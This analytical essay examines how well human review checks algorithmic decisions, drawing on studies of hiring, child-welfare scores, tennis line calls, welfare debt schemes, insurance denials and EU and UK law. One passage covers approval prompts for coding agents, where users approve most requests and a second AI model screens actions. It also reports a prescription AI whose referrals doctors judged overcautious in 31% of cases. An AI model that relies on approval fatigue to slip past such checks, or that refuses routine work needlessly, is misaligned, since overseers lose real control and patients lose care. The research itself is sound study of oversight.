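Employers face a severe selective labels problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have worked out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, avoided this problem by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers had the rating, the résumé and an interview, and could hire whomever they liked.

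Firms introduced the test at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than workers hired without it. The longer stays are valuable because the typical worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days, having spent weeks in paid training.

For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating whom the manager passed over. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible, since a manager with only green applicants cannot make any. If three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, she makes two exceptions because she passed over two greens for one yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so her exception rate is a third. The average across all groups of applicants was 22%.

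Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who were choosing from similar applicants and found that those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. At the firms that recorded output per hour, these workers weren't more productive either. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something important, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The managers had private information about every applicant, but on average their use of it did not justify the overrides.

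The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The data include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took jobs elsewhere appears to have preferred yellows. The result also describes managers who make many exceptions, and some of those exceptions were probably wise. Still, the result matches the evidence on judges. In both cases the humans had the advantage that people usually cite to justify human review, but most of them didn't benefit from it.

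### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

The case for keeping a person involved looks stronger when the system malfunctions. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call about possible abuse or neglect. The workers decided which calls to send for investigation. If the score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

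The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong data into the model, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. The fault allowed a comparison that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

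Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the county introduced the score, but the calls they chose afterwards matched the scores more closely. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a mark for mandatory investigation, yet they investigated only 66% of the marked calls, and only 57% of those marked because of the fault.

Workers did even better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were about equally likely to investigate calls that belonged in the mandatory group, whatever score they saw.

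The override rate would have been misleading here too. A manager who saw staff reject a third of the mandatory flags might have concluded that they were ignoring a good tool and tightened the rules, which would have forced them to accept more of the faulty scores.

Unlike the model, the workers heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's own database, where the entries were correct. So the fault had made their information better than the model's. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from the call and how much from the records. They think it also helped that the workers had learned the job before the score existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well.

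The workers may have done somewhat less well than these results suggest. Some of the recalculated scores reflect facts that emerged later, such as a change in which adult the county suspected, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had little effect. Opening a case is a social worker's judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

In the heart-sound experiment, physicians did worse as the AI failed, and few noticed that anything was wrong. They had only the same recording as the AI, while the hotline workers had a separate source of information. The comparison suggests that a person is better able to catch a broken system's errors when she can see the original records, not just the data the system received. For example, a loan officer who reads the applicant's bank statements could notice that the model has recorded an income of zero, but one who reads a printout of the model's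 inputs would see the same zero.

The county could have caught this fault without hotline workers by routinely comparing the model's inputs with the database, which would have been cheaper than having a person on every call. But somebody has to think of such a check before the fault occurs, whereas the workers caught errors that nobody had told them to look for.

### When the machine reviews the person

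In professional tennis, the machine can override the human, the reverse of the usual order. Officials call a ball in or out, and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge the call. Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras, then shows where the ball landed, and its ruling replaces the officials' call without anyone having to approve it.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied 698 men's tennis matches, 109 of them from tournaments where Hawk-Eye recorded the ball but players could not yet challenge calls. Tennis avoids most of the difficulties of studying bail or hiring. Hawk-Eye tracks every ball, so no outcomes are missing. The officials also have almost no private information, because the only question is where the ball landed, and Hawk-Eye measures that with an average error of 3.6 mm, according to its maker.

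Under review, the officials called more close balls in, even though they saw nothing new when they made a call, so their judgement responded to more than information. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is normally over. If it overturns an "out" call, the officials have already stopped a rally that should have continued, and the chair umpire must decide in front of the crowd whether to replay the point or award it. Officials seem to have learned to avoid this second, more embarrassing mistake. After Hawk-Eye exposed an error during a match, their next close calls also shifted away from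 that kind of error.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care because a machine would correct them. Officials' error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower when review was available, a difference that could be due to chance. Players have to challenge a call to have it reviewed, and they secured corrections for only about a third of the mistaken "in" calls near the line and a fifth of the mistaken "out" calls.

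The study compares earlier tournaments with later ones, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments observed in both periods, the shift near the line was in the same direction but about 30% smaller, and it could be due to chance.

A lender that let officers decide first and used a model as a check would face the same problem. Suppose the model reviewed approvals but not refusals, because bad loans cost money and lost customers are hard to count. An officer would soon learn that her refusals were never reversed. She might then refuse more doubtful applicants, with the same information as before, and the model would reverse her less often, which would look like an improvement in the records.

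### Low override rates in offices and on screens

Public offices tend to record much lower override rates than courts do. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. According to Spanish press reports, staff changed its result in about 3% of cases.

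In both systems, the people who could override had met the person concerned and asked the questions that produced much of the data the tool scored. They had at least as much information as the tool, and probably more. Judges with extra information disagreed with their tools in 18% to 25% of cases, so the override rates in these two systems look suspiciously low. But low rates don't prove inattention. A clerk who entered the answers herself may find little to correct, and a clerk who expects a supervisor to question every change has a good reason to leave the profile alone.

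Low override rates may also result from long use. In an opinion piece, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research, without giving figures, that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the system began to fail. His account still suggests that an organisation should watch how its override rate changes over time. A fall from 10% to 3% could mean that the model has improved, that staff have learned where it is reliable, or that they have stopped checking.

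Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, ask for approval before doing anything risky. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approved about 93% of its requests. The company treated this as a sign of fatigue and introduced a mode in which another AI model screens the actions. In 2025 it had reported that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer cut requests by about 84% in the company's internal use.

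The approval rate cannot show whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests would do damage, and a user approves 93% of requests. Of the 70 she refuses, at least 65 are harmless, and she may have refused those because she wanted the work done another way. The 5 dangerous requests could all be among the 70 she refuses or all among the 930 she approves. She and the agent also have different information, since the agent has read the code and she knows what she wants from it.

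Anthropic's other usage figures suggest that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to supervising the agent, which they can still stop. New users let it run without asking for approval in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted it more often while it worked. Nobody can say which group was safer without records of what the interruptions prevented.

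## Case reports: nominal sign-off, no sign-off and a refusal that mattered

Inquiries and investigative reporters reconstruct individual decisions, so they can sometimes find out what a person's involvement prevented or failed to prevent. The table sets out six cases, two of which the organisations concerned dispute. The important details in each case are what the system concluded, what the person saw, how long she had to decide, and whether she could have known more than the system did.

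| Case | What the system concluded | What a person saw before it took effect | Time per case | What more a person could have found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A welfare recipient hid income | Nothing | None | The recipient's pay in each fortnight |
| MiDAS, Michigan | A benefit claimant committed fraud | Nothing in most cases | None in most cases | The claimant's pay in each week |
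| Cigna, as reported | A medical test didn't suit the diagnosis | A batch of claims | 1.2 seconds on average | The patient's file |
| Lavender, as reported | A person was a militant | Mainly whether the person was male | About 20 seconds | The raw intelligence |
| Petrov, Soviet Union | The US had launched five missiles | The warning and the other instruments | Minutes | What a real attack would look like |
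| Utah prescriptions | A patient could safely renew a medicine | The patient's answers and prescription record | Not fixed | Test results and the full health record |

### Accusations without a signature

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax data to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax data gave yearly totals. According to Information Age, the department divided each total by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

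Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. She earned $26,000 over the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treats her as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed.

A royal commission later found that the department did nothing to investigate such mismatches before demanding an explanation, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). People had to prove that they owed nothing, and some probably paid because they couldn't. JURIST reports 470,000 wrongful debts, Mortgage Business reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. The figures differ partly because they measure different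 things.

An official who had only the department's two figures could have spotted the flaw, because a yearly total can't show in which fortnights someone worked. A required signature might therefore have helped even with equal information, but only if the official had been free to reject the method. Tribunal members had that freedom, but they could cancel only individual debts, not the rule that produced them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that they struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019.

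Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits, and its records allow a rough comparison between decisions made with and without staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state's first review covered 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

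The final review was larger, covering 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal, according to State of Michigan figures. The computer had settled 40,195 of them alone, and reviewers reversed 85% of those. It had started the other 22,589 and then passed them to investigators. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals in total, which implies that reviewers reversed about 44% of the cases that had gone to an investigator.

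The investigators' accusations were thus wrong about half as often as the computer's. That doesn't prove that the investigators halved the errors, because the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with. More than four in ten of their accusations were still wrong, which makes the process a very poor check.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) gave a likely reason about halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals up to then, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. An investigator working from that average would make the same mistake as the computer, although a call to the employer could have corrected it. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did better because they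 could look at the original records.

The agency said that after August 2015 only trained staff decided fraud cases, but John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding them automatically. People outside an agency can't easily settle a dispute like this. According to the University of Michigan (2024), MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

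### Signatures at speed

Cigna, a large US health insurer, had doctors sign its refusals. A program called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests the company accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the investigative newsroom ProPublica in 2023 that company doctors could then reject the claims without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

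At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took the doctors a combined 100 hours over two months. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Reading each for one minute would have taken 1,000 hours, more than the 744 hours in even the longest month.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to pay claims for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving those with the right diagnosis codes. Members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to review their claims thoroughly. The law has its own tests for whether such a signature counts as a human decision.

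The timings are fairly strong evidence because they come from the company's records. They show that the doctors can't have read the files, but not that the refusals were wrong. If a plan doesn't pay for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, a doctor who read the file for an hour might still refuse the claim. Reading the file would help only where it contained a reason for the test that the codes left out. Former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay the bill instead of appealing, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), so few mistaken refusals would come to light.

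The stakes were far higher in Gaza, and the facts are harder to establish. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account by Yuval Abraham, based on unnamed intelligence sources, of an AI system called Lavender. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, for possible air strikes, in the first weeks of the war, and officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male. The sources also said the army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

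If the account is right, the check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman, so it would miss a man with no connection to any armed group. If the 10% applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake, though the sources did not say that the army attacked everyone on the list.

The Israeli army disputes the account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Its statement, quoted by The Conversation, says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both accounts have software examining the data first. They differ on how carefully a person checks what it finds. Both could be true, because the army's statement describes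 what analysts must do and the sources describe what they did.

The 20-second figure comes from people's recollections, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds came from company documents. Only the army could produce records that would settle the matter. Calling the system advisory doesn't settle it, because the sources also say that a person approved each target.

The Cigna doctors and, by the sources' account, the Israeli officers could have learned more than the systems used. These cases therefore don't show how much human sign-off matters when the person and the system have the same information. They do show that a person's access to more information may make no difference if nobody requires them to use it or gives them time to.

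### The officer who reported a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system when it reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov later told Time that the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty". He correctly told his commanders that it was a false alarm. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

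Petrov had three reasons to doubt the warning. According to History, his training had taught him that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing. But the radar would have picked up incoming missiles only some minutes after the satellites, so its lack of early detections was weak evidence.

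The computer reported five missiles, so it had the same count Petrov did. He recognized that so small an attack was suspicious, but the computer had no rule for that. Engineers could have written one, and they later changed the software to filter out such reflections. But like the hotline workers, Petrov caught an error that nobody had planned for.

Petrov was much less sure than the legend suggests. He put the chance that the warning was real at 50-50, so his extra knowledge had made him doubt it without settling the question. At even odds, the right choice depends on which mistake is worse. Passing on a false warning might start a nuclear war, and dismissing a true one would use up some of the few minutes his country had to respond. Petrov told Time that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. But in an Associated Press interview the same year, published in the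 Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about that and only had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He was remembering events from 32 years earlier, so neither version is certain.

Petrov's job was to report warnings, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. RallyPoint reproduces a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack. The statement may be self-serving, but if it is true, the lack of radar confirmation could have prevented a launch even if Petrov had passed the warning on.

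### Utah's plan to remove the doctor's approval

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews patients' existing prescriptions. A state office runs the trial, and the terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

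A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system also checks Surescripts, a record of the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed to her. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or renew a controlled drug. The doctor's role shrinks over three phases.

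| Phase | Patients | What the doctor does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Advisory AI |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Reviews each renewal afterwards | Autonomous AI decision |
| Three | All later patients | Reviews a monthly sample of 5–10% | Autonomous AI decision |

Even in the later phases, a pharmacist has to dispense the medicine. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

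The trial was still in the first phase in October 2026. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Utah has written down how it will stop requiring the doctor's approval but hasn't yet done so.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it referred a case instead, they thought its caution was justified 69% of the time and excessive 31%. At these rates, doctors reviewing 1,000 requests would object to about 65 of the 720 renewals and find about 87 of the 280 referrals unnecessary. Agreement rose to 97% after a second review, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). If that figure applies to the renewals, about 22 objections would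 remain.

Many of the objections may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a doctor would probably object to another doctor's renewals about as often as to the AI's.

Agreement is a weak measure of safety for other reasons too. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. They were reviewing decisions the AI had already made, which may have influenced them. Yesil, a physician, adds that agreement measures compliance with a protocol and doesn't show that patients avoid harm.

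About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors could stop any renewal they objected to, so this record reflects their decisions as well as the AI's. It also covers few renewals. If all 250 patients had made one request each, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals. No serious harm in 180 renewals is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 60.

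This is the closest of the six cases to equal information, because the doctors mainly review the AI's exchanges with patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record could add for both, including kidney function, blood pressure and notes from recent hospital stays. It also argues that ordinary renewals often rely on equally little information, since a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. The office therefore decided not to require access to the record, and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share it or take a free video appointment. The memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which most of these medicines treat.

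In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the trial to stop. The state refused the next day, pointing out that a doctor reviewed every decision in phase one. That defense covers only phase one, which the plan is designed to end. In May the office proposed further safeguards, which would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list of about 190 medicines and have the AI ask patients on three anti-clotting drugs about bleeding before each renewal.

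In the agreement, the state also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the doctor is the named prescriber but is shielded from discipline. Patients can still sue Doctronic. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice, and the May memorandum called for removing that clause.

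Utah announced three more health trials on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In one, August AI's system will renew prescriptions. Prescribers will review the renewals beforehand at first, and only afterwards in later phases.

### Why the cases give no rates

In the four cases that ended in failure or alleged failure, someone could have found better information, but the process gave nobody enough time or reason to look for it. Two of those processes had a person sign off and two mostly didn't. Petrov had only minutes, but he used what he knew. The cases suggest that it matters more whether a person examines anything beyond the system's output than whether she signs off.

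These cases can't show how often such outcomes occur, because people remember them for their failures or their fame. Suppose 100 agencies automate their decisions and 5 fail badly. If reporters cover only 4 of the failures, every published case is a failure. The published record would look the same if 50 agencies had failed and reporters had covered only 4. It also leaves out officials who quietly corrected a bad recommendation.

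Petrov is famous because he was right. An officer who passed on a false warning that his superiors then dismissed would probably have remained unknown, and no officer could have dismissed a true warning, because no real attack ever came. We therefore can't infer from Petrov's one success how good such officers' judgement was.

The figures in each case have similar gaps. MiDAS's 93% is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, and it leaves out every claim the system let through. We can't tell from Cigna's 300,000 denials how many a careful doctor would have reversed. Michigan's comparison of computer and investigator comes closer to what a lender would want to know, but both figures come from a system the state reviewed because it was failing. Utah chose its measures before the trial began, so it could eventually produce a fair rate, but only if independent reviewers judge the renewals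 without seeing what the AI decided.

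## How law separates advice from automated decision

Cigna doctors reportedly signed refusals in 1.2 seconds each, though they had the power to approve every claim. Whether those refusals legally count as human decisions depends on the test a court applies. The court may consider who signed, who actually influenced the outcome, or what the doctors were able to know.

Comparing two hypothetical loan officers shows how much the choice of legal test matters. Both have only the file that the model used, and both can refuse to sign. The careful officer reads every file and usually agrees with the model, while the careless officer signs without reading. The table applies eight rules to them, replacing the loan officer with a judge, manager or clinician where a rule concerns one of those roles.

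| Rule | What the result depends on | Careful officer | Careless officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Who has real influence | Human decision, unless an outside score settles nearly every case | Automated decision |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Whether people can understand and override the system | Adequate oversight if she understands the model | Probably inadequate |
| UK, Article 22A | Who has real influence | Human decision | Automated decision |
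| Wisconsin, *State v. Loomis* | What reasons the judge gives | Lawful | Unlawful, but hard to detect |
| California privacy rules | Whether a person analyses the output and can change the decision | Human decision | Automated decision |
| California, SB 947 | Whether a person corroborates the output | Lawful | Unlawful |
| US, FDA test for clinical software | Whether the clinician could check the reasoning | No device regulation if she could | The same |
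| Australia, *Pintarich* | Whether a person reached a conclusion | A decision | Possibly no decision at all |

None of these rules requires the person to know anything about the case that the model doesn't.

### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

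Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a lender can't avoid it just by having someone sign each letter. Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who does this meets the standard even if she knows nothing that the model doesn't. An officer who reads only a summary of the file would still fail, however carefully she thought about it.

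Under the guidelines, someone who reviews an automated decision after the fact must also consider any new information the applicant provides, so she can end up knowing more than the model did. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals rest on an error only the applicant could point out, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. A careful officer who signs all 1,000 letters will find none of the 50. If the model issues the refusals by itself and 10 of the 50 applicants ask for a human review, the reviewer can correct those 10. Refused applicants may therefore be worse off when an officer's signature takes the lender outside Article 22, unless the lender also lets them appeal against signed refusals.

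### A score that settles the case

A credit agency is a harder case because it formally makes no decision. SCHUFA, a German agency, estimates how likely a consumer is to repay and supplies that score to banks. In the leading judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and maintained that its clients made the actual decisions.

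The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that a score below the bank's requirement led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when the score plays this "determining role", calculating it is already an automated decision, and the agency must qualify for one of the exceptions to Article 22. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain it would fall on the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

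So the judges gave more weight to the agency's influence than to the bank's formal authority. They relied on the finding that low scores led to refusals. But when a bank's officers have the same information as the model, that finding doesn't show how much the score affected their decisions. Suppose two banks each refuse 960 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. At one, the officers would have refused 500 of those 960 without seeing the score, so the score changed the result for 460 people. At the other, they would have refused 940, so it changed the result for 20.

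A bank could find out which description fits it by hiding the score from its officers in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did with bail recommendations. The CJEU had no such evidence. It referred to a bank that "draws strongly" on the score, which suggests that the test is the score's effect on the decision. The bank whose officers would have refused 940 anyway could therefore reasonably argue that its officers make the decisions, but it would need records to prove it.

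The ruling applies less clearly to a lender with its own model. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties: the applicant, the agency and the bank. A lender that built its own model can explain the score and must answer for the refusal, so the gap that concerned the court doesn't arise. But if a score with a determining role is already a decision when an agency calculates it, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be a decision when the lender calculates it. On that reading, the decision has already been made when the careful officer receives the file.

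The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrets has to show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

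This ruling could leave the applicant knowing more about the decision than the officer who signs it. He might learn that an extra €200 of monthly income would have produced an offer, while the officer has seen only the score and the file. The GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation for automated decisions, so an applicant may lose it if an officer reviews the case carefully enough for the refusal to count as a human decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act narrows that gap by entitling people to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, even if a person made the decision.

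### Reviewers who change nothing

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over its deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or that their role was much more than symbolic. In related rulings the same day, the appeal court ordered Uber and its rival Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected their work.

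The company therefore has the burden of showing that its reviewers affect decisions, which is hard when they have the same information as the software. A careful reviewer who mostly agrees with the software will rarely override it, so Uber would have needed other evidence of her work, such as her notes on each case or the view she wrote down before she saw the software's conclusion.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations. The authority considered deactivations for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings to be automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it. It also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers it was making such decisions, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*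 (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's site. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

Adding a person wouldn't necessarily have improved the deactivations for low ratings. If the software closes the account of anyone whose average falls below a threshold, an employee who sees only the average and the threshold can do little except check the arithmetic. She could make a difference if she had information the software didn't use, such as individual ratings showing that three angry passengers had all complained about the same closed road.

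Hennis proposes checking that a reviewer has authority to reach a different outcome, access to the reasons the software flagged this person, and enough time and standing to disagree. These checks are sensible, but he adds that the reviewer should depart from the software "often enough to prove the route is real". When both have the same information, that requirement would penalize good reviewers, who should rarely disagree with accurate software.

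### Proposals to change Article 22

Under the current Article 22, a lender that wants to automate decisions without asking for consent usually has to argue that automation is necessary for the contract. That argument is harder to make if an officer could decide equally well from the same file. In the economic models, by contrast, the officer's equal information is a reason the lender can do without her.

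The European Commission proposed removing this difficulty in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposed wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

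National governments may not accept the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise from the Council, where the governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but that position may differ from the draft. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that talks with the European Parliament begin once its members have settled their own position. The existing wording applies until the Council and Parliament agree.

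### Oversight without a signature

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include judging people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

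Neither duty requires a person to authorise each decision. A lender whose model sends the letters automatically could comply with Article 14 if trained supervisors watched the model and could reverse its decisions, although the lender would also have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 comes close to requiring individual authorisation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

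The two people who check a match usually compare the same pictures as the software did, so under this rule the people and the software have the same information. How much protection the rule gives depends on whether the two checkers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms a fifth of the software's false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, a fifth still get through, the same as with one checker.

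Article 14 requires the overseer to understand the system. A loan officer may have the same information about an applicant as the model but not know that the model was trained on data from years of economic growth, so she can't tell when its estimates are likely to be wrong. Even a careful officer therefore meets the standard only if the lender has taught her how the model fails.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article on the AI part of the omnibus, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, companies may not know how to comply. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has said exactly how to carry out human oversight or who should do it.

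The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement before a mission, so the directive doesn't require a person to authorise each target.

### Red, amber and green applicants in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in making it. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

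The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has applied this test to recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* defines a person's involvement as meaningful if they can have real influence on the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers told the ICO that their scoring tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose which candidates advanced. But the ICO found that managers often didn't look at the low scorers. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

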